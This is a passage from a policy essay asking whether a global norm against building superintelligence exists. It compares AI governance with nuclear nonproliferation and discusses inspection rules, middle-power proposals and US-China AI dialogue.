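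Fewer than half of American voters share their president's view that competition with China is highly important, so a future president could describe the national interest differently without defying most of the public. A Republican successor would have less freedom to do so than a Democratic one, because Republicans attach more importance to the competition than Democrats do.

### Whether a norm against frontier AI exists

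A norm against superintelligence would mean that governments regarded building it as illegitimate, whether or not they expected punishment. One sign of a norm is that violators try to hide or excuse what they do, as India did when it called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Governments show no such embarrassment about AI. Campaigners want the word "superintelligence" to carry a stigma, but the Trump administration and its partners in the San Francisco declaration use it as a slogan.

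Many of the people building AI admit the danger. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. But believing that AI is risky is different from believing that no one may build it, and the executives keep building partly because they expect others to. This is closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma than to a norm.

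There is more agreement on a weaker rule, that companies should let outsiders check their most powerful models and should report serious incidents. Versions of it appear in California's law, the EU's AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the voluntary accord. It resembles the NPT's Article III inspections without the Article II promise not to build nuclear weapons. Such checks could help enforce a limit if governments later agreed on one, but they can also make people comfortable with ever more capable systems.

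The United States helped the nonproliferation norm spread by backing it, but it does not support a norm against building frontier AI. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, wants middle powers such as Australia to lead instead by drafting rules that rival great powers would not propose to each other. His main proposals are that a human must authorise any use of lethal force and that the great powers keep a direct line for crises caused by automated systems. He chose these because a state gains from following them even if its rivals do not. Pope Leo XIV warned in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI must not erode human dignity, especially in war.

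These are mainly norms about use, and states can accept them while building whatever they like. Australia could persuade others more easily if it were giving something up, as Sweden was when it argued for the NPT after ending its own weapons preparations, but Amir accepts that Australia will not build frontier AI in any case. A state such as South Korea, which is paying for its own models, would have more credibility if it declined to train beyond some limit, but its government is trying to catch up.

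Fear of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi Jinping's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither step limits what either country may build. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties, since companies would have to agree as well as countries.

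Hatz's review suggests two conditions under which this could change. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the shock of the atomic bomb made governments between 1944 and 1951 take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. Boudreaux and colleagues hold that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A serious AI accident could supply a similar shock, but the post-war proposals failed even after the atomic bomb, partly because of secrecy and domestic politics. Campaigners would need support in Congress and a plan China could accept before such an accident, because public alarm might fade too quickly for them to arrange either afterwards.
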